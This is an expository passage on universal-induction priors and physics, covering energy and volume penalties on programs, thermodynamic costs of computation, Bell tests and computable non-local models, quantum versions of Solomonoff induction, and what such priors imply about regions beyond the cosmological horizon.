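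If the holographic principle holds, gravity would make the sum converge even in infinite space. Lloyd notes that, under this principle, the information a region can hold grows with its surface area, not its volume. The number of machines then grows more slowly than e^(λV) for any positive λ. However, when λ is small, the total weight of machines of a given size peaks at a very large radius. With λ set to ln 2 per cubic nanometre, the peak is at about 10^42 metres, far beyond the observable universe's radius of about 4 × 10^26 metres. The holographic limit by itself would therefore not stop large machines from dominating inside the observable universe.

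In physics, temperature reflects how quickly the number of states grows with energy. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) applies this to programs, treating length as energy, and concludes that the temperature depends on the choice of universal machine. Volume priors have a similar problem, because the threshold for λ depends on how many working machines fit into a given space. That number depends on the physics and on what we accept as a machine.

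### Charging for energy

Özkural also defines complexity as the least energy, or the least action (energy multiplied by time), needed to emit a message. Each measure can cover the machine's operation, its construction or both, which makes six variants.

For a source in thermal equilibrium, Özkural proposes the Boltzmann distribution, with weights proportional to e^(−E/kT). Each additional kT ln 2 of energy, the same amount as in Landauer's limit, then halves the prior probability. If E includes mass, adding one electron to a machine at room temperature halves its probability about 29 million times. Computers and living things are also not in thermal equilibrium, so the argument for this distribution doesn't cover the sources people most often want to predict.

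A milder proposal follows the pattern of Levin complexity. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, defines the energy-bounded entropy of x as

H_e(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ energy(p), over all programs p that print x.

If every step uses the same energy, replacing running time with energy changes Levin complexity only by a constant. The difference is no longer constant when keeping a bit in memory also uses energy, because the total then depends on memory multiplied by time. Özkural gives the example of a Turing machine whose tape grows by one cell at each step. After t steps, it has used t(t + 1)/2 cell-steps. A run of 2^30 steps therefore adds 30 bits to Levin complexity and about 59 bits to the energy-based measure.

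Because H_e uses the logarithm of energy, changing the unit of energy leaves all comparisons between programs unchanged. Measuring in electronvolts instead of joules, for example, adds about 62 bits to every program's total. In a prior such as e^(−λV), a change of unit without a matching change of λ alters every comparison. But H_e replaces only running time and still includes program length, so it needs a universal machine as much as Levin complexity does.

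### A 400-bit limit on search

Özkural combines Levin search with Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations, the most the universe could have performed so far. Levin search works like FAST and finds a program of H bits that runs for t steps within t · 2^(H+1) steps. Since 10^120 is about 2^398.6, setting t = 1 gives H + 1 ≤ 398.6, so H can be at most 397.6. Without prior information, the search could not have been guaranteed to find a more complex source.

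The assumption that t = 1 is generous, because a machine needs at least one step to read each bit of a program. Counting only those steps lowers the limit to about 389 bits. If testing the right program takes 10^30 steps, the limit is 298 bits.

Other assumptions would raise the limit. Lloyd's operations are quantum operations, and Grover's quantum search algorithm needs only about the square root of the usual number of trials. If it could run on all programs at once, the limit would be nearly 800 bits. Learning in stages helps far more. Finding a 400-bit program in one go may take 2^401 trials, or about 5 × 10^120. If the program consists of two 200-bit parts that we can recognise separately, the two searches together take about 6 × 10^60. Özkural reaches the same conclusion about learning in stages.

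The result limits someone who searches from inside the universe. It gives no reason to lower the prior weight of a 500-bit hypothesis, which someone might still find through a lucky guess or a good theory.

### How much heat does a program need?

*Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2019) calculates how much heat a computation has to release. The result doesn't support replacing program length with energy, even though a longer program means more bits to handle.

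They first consider a physical computer that wastes no energy on average when its programs come from coin flips. A program p then generates

heat(p) = kT ln 2 · (length(p) − K(output)), up to a constant.

Landauer's limit explains the formula. Many programs print the same output, so a machine that keeps only the output loses the information about which program it ran. All the programs that print x have a combined weight of about 2^(−K(x)), and one program of l bits contributes 2^(−l). Its share is 2^(−(l − K(x))), so identifying it from x takes l − K(x) bits. Erasing these bits takes at least kT ln 2 of energy each.

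Suppose a million-bit string has a shortest program of 1,000 bits. A program that contains the string and prints it is about 999,000 bits longer than necessary, and running it at room temperature releases about 3 × 10^(−15) joules. Running the 1,000-bit program releases no more than a small constant amount of heat, and the same bound holds for the shortest program of any string. The least heat needed to produce a string is therefore bounded by a constant, while Kolmogorov complexity has no upper bound, so a prior based on least heat could not distinguish simple strings from complex ones.

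Kolchinsky and Wolpert also describe a computer that releases kT ln 2 · K(p | output) of heat when it runs a program p, where K(p | output) is the length of the shortest description of p given its output. Up to a constant, no machine with a computable heat function releases less. Running a program that contains a string and prints it releases almost no heat on this computer, because the string is enough to reconstruct the program.

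The constant conceals a trade-off. Let K(p | output) be the information that the computation destroys. Then, up to a fixed constant,

heat/(kT ln 2) + K(heat function) + K(input–output map) ≥ K(p | output).

An all-purpose eraser has a short description, but it releases about 3 × 10^(−15) joules of heat when it erases a million random bits. A device built to swap one particular million-bit string with a row of zeros can erase that string without releasing any heat, but its design contains all million bits. We can avoid the heat only by putting the information into the machine, which lowers the machine's probability under a prior based on program length.

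Running time hardly affects these heat results. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat the whole computation as one transformation, so in the first design two programs with equal lengths and equal outputs release the same heat, up to the constant, even if one takes 2^60 times as many steps. They expect a machine that works step by step to release more, but leave that case open. The Margolus–Levitin limit relates speed to the energy a computer has while it runs, and Lloyd stresses that the computer need not give off this energy as heat. Anyone defining an energy prior must therefore specify whether it counts the energy the computer has or the heat it gives off.

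### Signal delay as a cost

If a signal crossed a long wire as quickly as a short one, a circuit could find any one of n stored bits in about log₂ n steps by halving the remaining choices at each step. But if each memory cell takes up one cubic nanometre, a memory of 2^90 bits fills a cube about one metre wide, and light needs 3.6 nanoseconds to cross it. A cube holding eight times as many bits is twice as wide, so light takes twice as long to cross it.

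A realizable-speed prior takes signal delay into account. It gives the highest probability to the algorithm that produces the answer in the least time under a chosen model of physics. In a simple model, each gate takes a fixed amount of space and time, each wire takes space and time in proportion to its length, and no two parts can overlap. If heat has to escape through the computer's surface, the number of gates within a radius r grows only as r², which makes large memories even slower.

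The next table shows what one look-up in a memory of 2^90 bits would cost if weight fell in inverse proportion to time.

| Memory | Time for one look-up grows as | Charge for 2^90 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit with instant wires | log n | 6.5 bits |
| Three-dimensional block | n^(1/3) | 30 bits |
| Block limited by heat | n^(1/2) | 45 bits |
| Single tape of a Turing machine | n | 90 bits |

Running time on a Turing machine already includes a delay for distance, and this delay is too large because the tape has only one dimension. The slowdowns between the last three rows are polynomial, so the prediction theorems for speed priors still apply. However, the odds between two programs can change a lot, especially if one uses much more memory than the other.

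The proposal is meant partly to discourage giant look-up tables. If signals cross wires instantly, a table that lists every answer is fast, and a prior based only on speed may favor it over a rule that takes longer to calculate. With real wires, signal delay makes larger tables slower, so the prior penalizes long descriptions even though it doesn't include length directly.

Signal delay penalizes long programs too weakly to replace length altogether. A program of l bits fills l cells, and a signal crosses them in a time proportional to l^(1/3). Weighting by 1/time therefore penalizes the program by about (log₂ l)/3 bits. For a million-bit program that is under 7 bits, compared with a million in the Solomonoff prior. Since the number of possible blocks doubles with each added cell, large blocks would again dominate. To prevent this, weight would have to fall at least as fast as 2^(−r³) with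 the distance r that a signal travels, which amounts to penalizing volume. Baez and Stay note that penalizing running time alone has a related problem, because on some machines infinitely many programs stop immediately and their weights add up to infinity.

Delay also differs from the total number of operations. Consider a cubic world in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbours. A single processor has to update every cell in turn, so doubling the width of the world multiplies the work by eight and adds three bits to the penalty. A machine with one processor per cell updates them all at once, so a wider world takes no longer to update. A prior that penalizes elapsed time on such a machine therefore doesn't penalize a world for its size, while a prior that penalizes operations, energy or volume does.

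### Can physics supply the reference machine?

Özkural not only changes the unit in which complexity is measured but also proposes the universe itself as the universal machine. This would answer the objection that any string looks simple on a strange enough machine, because a machine with the string built in needs extra matter to store it, which adds to its volume. According to Özkural, it would also remove some of the arbitrary constants in the theory. The shortest program for two messages is normally as long as their separate descriptions plus some code to join them. If one machine emits a photon and another detects it, no joining code is necessary. But someone still has to place the second machine where the photon will arrive, and specifying that position also takes information.

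The universe would be an awkward machine to program. Özkural concedes that it is the lowest-level computer possible and that nobody has a complete description of how it computes. It also contains no knowledge of any particular subject, which is why Solomonoff set aside an objective machine of this kind. To remedy this, Özkural proposes attaching a memory bank that holds what the observer already knows.

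A deeper objection is that we need physics to define simplicity, but scientists choose between physical theories partly by their simplicity. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, calls this a regress, because choosing either the simplest reference machine or the simplest physics requires a measure of simplicity. He answers that we can provisionally accept a theory of physics and define simplicity relative to it, although simplicity is then no longer the fundamental principle by which we understand the universe.

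Özkural replies instead that evolution produced brains capable of induction without first proving that induction works. This may explain how people came to reason inductively, but it doesn't justify doing so, and the evidence for evolution depends on induction too.

Today's physics can be used to measure hypotheses even if it turns out to be wrong. A universal machine designed with it can still run programs that describe a different physics, so describing the true theory would require at most an added interpreter. But today's physics is not a sound basis for a strict limit on the size of hypotheses. Özkural sets such a limit by giving zero probability to anything with much greater entropy than the observable universe. With Lloyd's figures, a world that needs 10^100 bits would be impossible if only matter stores information, but possible if gravity does too. Someone who gave that world zero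 probability under the first theory could never correct the mistake, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The prior would also no longer be universal, since the limit would leave only finitely many machines.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* accepts that a reference machine can come from physics, but requires only that people share one. Everything else they know goes on a separate tape that the machine can read. Anyone who prefers another machine can store an interpreter for it on the tape, so their programs include a few bits that locate the interpreter instead of the whole interpreter. The paper proves that another predictor can beat this version of the Solomonoff prior by at most the amount of information about the data that the predictor contains and the tape does not, up to a constant. It therefore replaces absolute simplicity with how easily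 something can be reached from the information a reasoner already has.

This is a good answer for prediction. It is less helpful for comparing two world programs that print the same data, because their odds still depend on the choice of tape.

### No computer can predict everything around it

Even if we settled all these choices and built the best possible computer, it would still be part of the world it was trying to predict. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* builds on Wolpert's proof in Part I that no computer can be sure of correctly predicting every physical system outside it before the event. The result holds even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for an infinitely fast computer more powerful than any Turing machine.

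The definitions are broad enough to cover any device. A question divides the possible histories of the universe into groups, one for each answer. A computer is any system whose inputs we can set and whose outputs we can read as a question and an answer. Two computers are distinguishable if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other.

Two distinguishable computers, C and D, cannot both correctly answer every yes-or-no question about the other's output. Suppose we ask C whether D will answer yes, and D whether C will answer no. If both answer correctly and C answers yes, then D answers yes, which means that C answers no. If both answer correctly and C answers no, then D answers no, which means that C answers yes. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one computer gets an answer wrong, however fast they both are.

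Wolpert's argument, like Putnam's against computable universal predictors, sets a predictor against something that depends on the predictor's own output. Unlike Putnam's, it applies even to a device that could somehow calculate M. It doesn't show how often predictions fail, and most systems people want to predict are not computers set up to contradict the predictions. It also doesn't apply to a machine outside the universe that computes the universe's whole history, so it gives no evidence against world programs.

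Wolpert also defines a physical counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity, called prediction complexity, which depends on a reference computer in much the same way. He proves that either the laws of our universe rule out a certain type of computation, or only one version of prediction complexity can apply throughout the universe. In the second case, physics would remove the choice of reference computer, at least for this measure, but the theorem doesn't determine which case is ours.

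## Can a prior over programs accommodate quantum physics and non-local correlations?

M and the speed priors are defined using classical universal machines. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurements, and it allows distant particles to be correlated in ways that no local classical mechanism can reproduce. M can handle both because it ignores time and distance. If a prior penalizes computation time, the weight it gives quantum physics depends heavily on whether the reference machine is classical or quantum.

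### A Bell test in numbers

A non-local correlation is a statistical link between distant measurements that no local model with pre-set values can reproduce. Physicists look for such links with a Bell test, named after John Bell. In the simplest version, CHSH (for Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt), a source sends one photon of an entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each of them picks setting 0 or 1 for a polarisation measurement and gets a result of +1 or −1. Let E(x, y) be the average product of their results when Alice uses setting x and Bob uses setting y. The CHSH number is

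C = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

Suppose each photon leaves the source with a pre-set result for each setting, a₀ and a₁ for Alice's photon and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. One pair then contributes

a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

Since b₀ and b₁ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. Every pair contributes +2 or −2, so C is at most 2 however the source varies its pairs.

For a suitable entangled state, quantum mechanics predicts E = cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the two measurements. Suppose Alice measures at 0° or 45° and Bob at 22.5° or −22.5°. Three of the four combinations are 22.5° apart and have a correlation of 0.707. The fourth, with both on setting 1, is 67.5° apart and has a correlation of −0.707. C is then 2√2, or about 2.83, the most quantum mechanics allows.

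The test can also be described as a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their results match, except that when both use setting 1, the results must differ. With random settings, they win at most 75% of rounds on average using pre-set values, and 85.4% using entangled photons. Neither player can use the photons to send a message, because each sees +1 half the time whatever the other does.

### A world program can share the settings

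A world program can keep both settings in memory, toss a coin for Alice's result, and then choose Bob's so that the pair wins with probability 85.4%. Only one bit, Alice's setting, has to reach the part of the program that computes Bob's result. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) mentions two known models with hidden influences of this kind, one by Toner and Bacon and the other Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have exact positions.

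M does not penalize this communication, because an instruction to read Alice's setting is equally long whether Bob is one metre or a billion light years away. The reasoner receives the data as a single string of settings and results, and a short program can calculate the quantum probabilities for that string. By dominance, M's predictions converge to the quantum figure of 85.4%.

*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025), which extends universal induction to quantum environments, instead claims that a classical Solomonoff mixture gives no weight to hypotheses that violate a Bell inequality. That would be true if the mixture contained only local hypotheses, but its programs don't have to be local. A classical computer with enough time can simulate a quantum one to any desired precision (Gács, *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy*).

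A prior that penalises signal delay does penalise the non-local program for sending Alice's setting to Bob. On a machine with one processor for each cubic nanometre of the world, where a signal crosses one cell per step, the setting needs 3 × 10^14 steps to reach Bob if he is 300 kilometres away. If the whole world waits for the signal at every update, the program runs 3 × 10^14 times as long as a local one, and a prior that weights by 1/time penalises it by about 48 bits. This penalty applies only once, while each photon pair adds evidence that favours the non-local program over the best local one by about 0.046 bits on average. About 1,040 pairs are therefore enough to offset the penalty.

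The inhabitants don't notice this delay, because their clocks stop while the machine waits. But the machine can't wait if it has to keep pace with the world, as it would if the universe itself were the reference machine. If such a machine were classical, Alice's setting would arrive too late, and C would stay at or below 2 unless the machine could predict her setting. Given experiments in 2015, Bendersky and colleagues consider it almost certain that nature exceeds this limit. Anyone who takes the reference machine from physics therefore has good reason to choose a quantum one.

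### Computable results would allow signalling

Bohmian mechanics and the Toner–Bacon model hide their influences well enough that nobody can send messages with them. Bendersky and colleagues proved that this secrecy fails if the results are computable. They treat the two measuring devices as boxes and assume three things:

- Two computable functions, A(x, y, n) and B(x, y, n), give Alice's and Bob's results in round n. They depend only on the two current settings and the round number.
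- The boxes violate a Bell inequality when fair coin tosses choose the settings.
- Alice and Bob know some computable upper bound on the running time of the functions.

Because the boxes are non-local, at least one person's result must depend on the other's setting in infinitely many rounds. Suppose Bob's result depends on Alice's setting in this way. If he knew the function B, he could look for a setting y at which B(0, y, n) and B(1, y, n) differ, use it, and read Alice's setting from his result. He doesn't know B, so he has to learn it.

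Alice and Bob agree on a schedule of learning rounds and signalling rounds. In learning rounds they use prearranged settings, and Bob searches for the first program within the time bound that fits his results so far. In signalling rounds, Alice uses a bit of her message as her setting, and Bob uses his current guess at B to choose his own setting and decode the result. Whenever a result contradicts his guess, he moves on to another program, so his guess is correct after finitely many mistakes.

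The schedule has to be unpredictable to any program that runs within the time bound. If rounds simply alternated, Bob might settle on a program that is right in the odd rounds, where he learns, but wrong in the even rounds, where he needs it. A slower program can generate an unpredictable schedule, so Alice and Bob don't need true randomness.

Bob never knows when he has finished learning, and there is no general limit on how long this takes. The proof only requires the time to be finite, because Alice and Bob could be so far apart that a light signal between them would take longer. But if B has a 200-bit program and Bob tests 10^20 programs per second, testing every program of that length would take more than 10^22 times the present age of the universe.

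Bendersky and colleagues conclude that, if observable signalling is impossible, some physical processes must be truly unpredictable. This follows only if the ban on signalling holds exactly and for unlimited time. No experiment has tested the ban that far, so a computable mechanism could be operating without anyone being able to exploit it. They defend the time bound by citing the physical limit on how many operations per second a given mass can perform. That limit applies to devices inside the universe and may not apply to a machine that computes the universe from outside.

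*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. If no program can compress the sequences of settings, and signalling is impossible, then no program can compute the results of some quantum measurements, even when given all the settings. But a finite program that computes a whole world, including the experimenters, can't produce incompressible settings.

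### Computable settings can fake a violation

*Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) describes how local devices in a fully computable world could win the CHSH game by predicting the settings. After each round, a device compares all the settings so far with the output of every program in some running-time class. It uses the first program that fits to guess the next settings. If the class includes the program that Alice or Bob is using, the guesses are eventually always right. The devices can then arrange their results in advance to imitate any correlation.

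The loophole works only in the long run, and the devices need large computers. Alice and Bob could avoid it by choosing settings with a quantum random generator, but they would then be relying on a non-local theory to test non-locality. A world program already contains the code that generates the settings, so it wouldn't have to learn them. It could compute them before the photons leave the source, without needing a message to pass between the stations.

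The 2014 paper also shows that an experimenter can detect computable choices in another setting. A computer sends Bob a stream of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The stream switches either between the states 0 and 1 or between two equal superpositions of them. Quantum theory assigns the same mixed state to both kinds of stream, so no measurement should tell them apart. But Bob can tell them apart by measuring alternate qubits in the two corresponding ways, because one list of results is then computable and the other looks like fair coin tosses.

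Bob finds the computable list by running all programs in parallel until one of length l reproduces the first k · l bits of either list. There are 2^l programs of length l, and each matches k · l random bits with probability 2^(−kl), so false matches are rare when k is large, with a total probability of about one in a thousand for k = 11. A modified version works even if noise flips up to about 21% of the results. Nobody could run this search for a long program, but it shows that pseudorandom choices are not equivalent to random ones, even in principle.

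### Why computable probabilities escape

The 2016 theorem requires a finite program that computes every result. M also includes hypotheses in which a program computes only the probabilities. On a monotone machine, such a program keeps reading coin flips from its input and turns them into results with the right frequencies. Bob then has no function B to learn, and his chance of seeing +1 remains one half whatever Alice does.

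Such a hypothesis doesn't lose weight as the data grow. Each sequence of n fair random results needs n extra input bits, but there are 2^n such sequences, so their weights add up to the same total as before.

Bendersky and colleagues note that their result is compatible with the usual interpretations of quantum mechanics because these include randomness. In the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement is random. Bohmian mechanics is deterministic, but its initial conditions are random and nobody can know them exactly. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) makes this precise for a theory in which exact particle positions determine measurement results. If the positions form an incompressible sequence, the quantum frequencies hold for every computable sequence of measurements. Someone who knew the exact positions could choose measurements that gave a regular pattern, but no program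 could generate those choices.

### Schmidhuber's hidden generator

Schmidhuber rejects true randomness. In 2003 he predicted that every apparently random event comes from a short, fast pseudorandom generator, based on the speed prior S and the assumption that a deterministic program computes the universe. He suggested looking for such generators in the decay of neutrons and in measurements on entangled particles, where he expected a non-local regularity. His example in the Serious Science lecture is the digits of π. A sequence such as 596 appears in them about once in a thousand places, as it would in random digits, yet a short program prints all the digits.

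The way S counts length also leads to this prediction. A program that copies n random bits from its input weighs about 2^(−2n) under S, ignoring the time penalty. There are 2^n possible strings, so the truly random histories together weigh about 2^(−n). A world with a 500-bit generator weighs about 2^(−1,000), however many bits the generator prints. After about a thousand random bits, S therefore gives more weight to the hidden generator.

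Under the 2016 variant of the speed prior, which counts length once, each copied string has weight 2^(−n), so the weights of all 2^n strings sum to a constant, and random histories together lose no weight relative to the generator. Schmidhuber's postulate about computing time is compatible with both priors, so it doesn't imply a generator without his further assumption that the world is deterministic.

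If his generator computed Bell results from the current settings and the round number, the signalling theorem would apply, and Bob could, given enough time, learn the generator and receive messages from Alice. If the generator also determined the settings, as a complete world program would, the theorem might not apply, because the experimenters could no longer choose a schedule that the boxes could not predict.

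Schmidhuber called the prediction verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within a time fixed in advance, and complained that few people had looked. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu, 2009) compared strings of 2^32 bits, about 4.3 billion, from a commercial quantum device and a Vienna laboratory with bits from π and from the generators in Mathematica and Maple. Some of the differences were statistically significant. This is evidence against those particular generators, but an imperfect detector could also cause such differences, and a better generator might pass the same tests. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010) explains that computability is a property of infinite sequences, so finite tests were not guaranteed to find any difference.

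A direct search would also take too long. A computer that tested a billion generators per second would need about 37 years to try every 60-bit generator and 40 trillion years to try every 100-bit one. Failing to find a generator is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Does large-scale quantum computing have to fail?

Schmidhuber also predicted that large-scale quantum computing "will not work well", because it would need exponentially growing resources. He expected algorithms that depend on truly random input from the environment to scale badly too.

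A classical description of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers. If a world program had to go through all of them for a 300-qubit calculation, it would need at least 2^300 steps, which would reduce its weight under S by a factor of about 2^300. A rival program could let quantum mechanics break down before that point. If the breakdown took 100 bits of extra code, that code would reduce the rival's weight by a factor of 2^200, because S counts length twice. The rival would then have about 2^100 times the weight of the first program. This assumes that no classical shortcut exists for the 300 qubits.

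In the lecture, Schmidhuber accepts that quantum computers may be good at simulating quantum systems, and expects only the code-breaking kind to fail. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a machine that could simulate any quantum system could simulate a code-breaking quantum computer. His exception for simulation makes sense only for systems that a classical computer could also simulate quickly.

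Noise is the main practical obstacle to large quantum computers. An error-correcting code spreads one logical qubit over several physical ones, and if the physical error rate is below a threshold, larger codes have lower logical error rates. Google reported error correction below the threshold in a 2025 *Nature* paper, which *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) cites. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a record-low failure rate of one in 200,000 on Quantinuum's Helios processor. The result suggests that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought.

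In *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition*, Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski (2026) used the same type of machine to add small numbers. With error detection, the estimated failure rate for adding one-bit numbers fell from 350 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000, although the lower figure comes from a single observed failure. Two-bit and three-bit additions also improved, while four-bit and five-bit additions ran just above the threshold.

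These results are progress against noise, but a laptop can easily simulate a five-bit addition, so they provide little evidence about quantum computations that would take exponential resources to simulate. A better test would be a calculation that no classical computer can finish in a reasonable time but whose answer is easy to check, such as factoring a very large number. Schmidhuber never said at what size quantum computers should start to fail, so no single success on a small machine refutes him.

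The forum post *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* reverses his argument. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer that can flip coins can solve reliably in polynomial time, and BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. The post argues that if our world runs on a classical computer, and worlds that are slow to compute have little weight, then the quantum effects we observe are evidence that a classical computer can simulate them quickly, which would make the two classes equal.

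Under this kind of prior, a successful quantum computer would raise the probability that a fast classical simulation exists. Someone who thinks such a simulation very unlikely on mathematical grounds should doubt the prior instead. One commenter on the post does, arguing that classical Turing machines reflect how people think about computation and that there is no reason they should be the simplest kind of computer for a universe.

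### Charging for time on a quantum machine

On a quantum reference machine, a calculation with 300 qubits and a million gates (elementary operations) takes about a million steps. The penalty for running time is then about 20 bits instead of at least 300, so it no longer gives a reason to expect quantum computers to fail.

*Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) defines the time-bounded quantum complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that runs within a given time and generates a quantum circuit that outputs the string with at least a given probability. This is never larger than the classical time-bounded complexity, because any classical computation is also a quantum computation.

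The choice between a quantum and a classical machine matters more than the choice between two classical ones. The prediction theorems for speed priors still hold if each machine can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. No known classical method simulates every quantum computer in polynomial time, so the theorems may fail when we move from a quantum machine to a classical one.

A quantum machine can also weaken the case for a hidden generator. If a program's weight includes the probability that its measurements give the observed results, a particular sequence of n fair results reduces the weight by a factor of 2^n, as it does under M, and the total weight of random histories no longer shrinks. If the definition instead requires every result to be part of the program, and counts length twice, the preference for a generator returns.

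If we choose a quantum machine because physics is quantum, we are using evidence to choose the prior, which leads back to the regress Goertzel described for physical measures of simplicity. Choosing a classical machine doesn't avoid the problem, since it makes large quantum computers improbable before anyone has tested them.

### Universal induction with quantum states

When time is free, a quantum machine adds little. Gács defines a universal quantum prior without one. He replaces probability distributions with density matrices, which give the probability of every result of every measurement on a system. A semi-density matrix is one whose total may fall below one, like a semimeasure. His universal matrix is

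**μ** = Σ m(ψ) |ψ⟩⟨ψ|, up to a constant factor,

where the sum covers all quantum states ψ with an exact finite description, and m(ψ) is the classical universal probability of that description. Gács proves that **μ** dominates every semi-density matrix that a program can approximate from below. This is the quantum counterpart of M's dominance. For a computable list of perfectly distinguishable states, the complexity of the i-th state equals K(i), up to a constant, so ordinary data keep their ordinary complexity.

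The complexity of a superposition is harder to measure. One can average the probabilities and then take the logarithm, or take the logarithms first and then average. For an equal superposition of the most and least probable among 2^100 basic states of **μ**, the first method gives a complexity of about 0 bits and the second about 50. Gács prefers the second method but studies both.

Other definitions start from programs. In *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity*, the programs consist of qubits, and changing the quantum machine alters complexity by at most a constant. Vitányi's definition uses ordinary bits and adds a penalty for inaccurate descriptions, which keeps the complexity of n qubits below about 2n. Perrier instead requires a fixed accuracy and notes that describing some states may then take exponentially many bits. He also acknowledges that there is no consensus on a quantum prior.

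Perrier builds on AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that uses a Solomonoff mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. The quantum version, QAIXI, weights each quantum environment Q by 2^(−K_Q(Q)), where K_Q(Q) is the length of its shortest quantum description. The agent learns through measurements, which change the state it is trying to learn, and it can't copy an unknown state to measure it again.

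The paper states a convergence theorem. After t rounds, the expected divergence between the true state and the agent's estimate is supposed to be at most

(K_Q(Q\*) · ln 2 + ln(1 + g)) / t,

where Q\* is the true environment and g is the total weight of its rivals divided by its own. The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't change too erratically, that the measurements are informative enough, and that g is finite. However, Perrier calls the proof an open question and gives only a sketch. The sketch argues that the improvements over t rounds add up to at most the initial divergence. Dividing by t then limits the average improvement per round, but doesn't show that the divergence left after t rounds is small.

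Predicting recorded results doesn't require this theorem, because the results are ordinary bits, and Solomonoff's classical bound covers them if a program can compute their probabilities from the measurement settings. Quantum hardware could still help an agent with limited time. Perrier gives the example of photons passing through a random optical network, whose output statistics are probably too hard for a classical computer to calculate quickly. In weakly entangled environments, a classical agent can do about as well as a quantum one.

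In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask how much faster a quantum computer could evaluate a prior. This changes the computer the reasoner uses, but not the weights of the programs. Their simplified speed prior considers only programs of the same length as the data. For n bits, the classical method takes about n⁴ · 2^n steps. Quantum counting, which estimates how many programs print the data but doesn't test each one, takes about n⁴ · 2^(n/2), which is about a million times fewer steps for 40 bits.

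Their second algorithm appears exponentially faster only because it measures each probability to within a fixed error. The probability of a random n-bit string is about 2^(−n), so the error has to be at least that small, which raises the running time to about n⁴ · 2^(2n). For 40 bits, this is a trillion times slower than the classical method. Catt and Hutter avoid the problem with a modified prior in which each program receives the past data as input. They conjecture that its forecasts are close enough to those of the speed prior. They also conjecture that their simplified prior is as hard to compute as any problem in #P, a class of counting problems that researchers generally believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently.

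## What do these priors say about things beyond the light cone?

Suppose someone sends a photon into the void between galaxy clusters. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, eventually nothing that happens to the photon can ever affect the sender. In his 2008 essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that the photon still exists after that point.

Yudkowsky's argument rests on program length. Solomonoff's theory counts the code in a program, but not the memory it uses or the steps it takes. Once a program describes how matter behaves in one galaxy, the same code can run a billion galaxies. A program that deletes a photon beyond the light cone needs an additional rule. As he puts it, "Extra quarks are free." He adds that a penalty for size would often have misled people in the past, because the universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than they thought.

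Schmidhuber made a similar argument in 2003. Nobody can check that apples fall on planets in other galaxies, but a theory with separate laws for those planets would be more complicated than a single law of gravitation.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the implied invisible from the additional invisible, and he applies this argument only to the first. The photon's survival follows from equations that observations support, so anyone who believes the equations already believes the photon still exists. The claim that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out is an additional belief. Nothing implies it, so it keeps the probability it had at the start. If describing an invisible event takes 30 extra bits, its odds start at about a billion to one against and stay there.

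### Where a truncated world can end

A truncated world computes only what can affect a given observer. If the cutoff is in the wrong place, its forecasts will be false. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates several possible boundaries and gives their present-day distances, assuming that the universe's expansion continues to accelerate.

| Region | Radius in billions of light years | What it contains |
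|---|---|---|
| Affectable | 16.5 | Places that a signal sent now can reach |
| Observable | 46.4 | Places whose earliest signals could have reached us by now |
| Eventually observable | 62.9 | Places whose earliest signals could ever reach us |
| Ultimately observable | 79.4 | Places that some traveller from Earth could ever observe |

A program that computes only the past light cone of the present moment can output the data observed so far, but it can't predict tomorrow's. The hypothesis that the world ends at the edge of what we can see today would also soon fail, because the matter of about 25 more galaxies comes into view each year. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023) also points out that we would be exactly at the centre of such a world, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

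A solar flare that began one minute ago is outside a person's past and future light cones, but a program that left it out would make a wrong forecast for the moment when its light arrives. This is a problem for the suggestion, made by one reader of Yudkowsky's essay, that nothing exists outside those two cones.

*Expanding Confusion*, a paper on common mistakes about cosmic expansion, describes the cosmological horizon as our past light cone at the end of time, so it encloses everything that can ever affect us. A program that computes only what is inside this boundary will forever print the same data as one that computes the full world. The boundary can include the early part of a galaxy's history and exclude the rest. For a galaxy halfway to the edge of the eventually observable region, only the first 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang can ever affect us.

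Yudkowsky's photon always stays inside the future light cone of the event that emitted it, but it eventually leaves the sender's horizon. If it left Earth today, a mirror could reflect it back to Earth only from within 8.25 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable region. It would pass that distance in roughly 12 billion years, and a world truncated at the horizon would no longer include it after that.

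These distances are correct only if dark energy, which is causing the acceleration, stays constant. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) warns that its conclusions about which events can ever affect each other could change if dark energy varies. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a model of weakening dark energy to recent surveys of galaxies and supernovae. Given the model's assumptions, the probability that the expansion eventually reverses is 93.8%, although it does not reverse with the parameter values that fit the data best.

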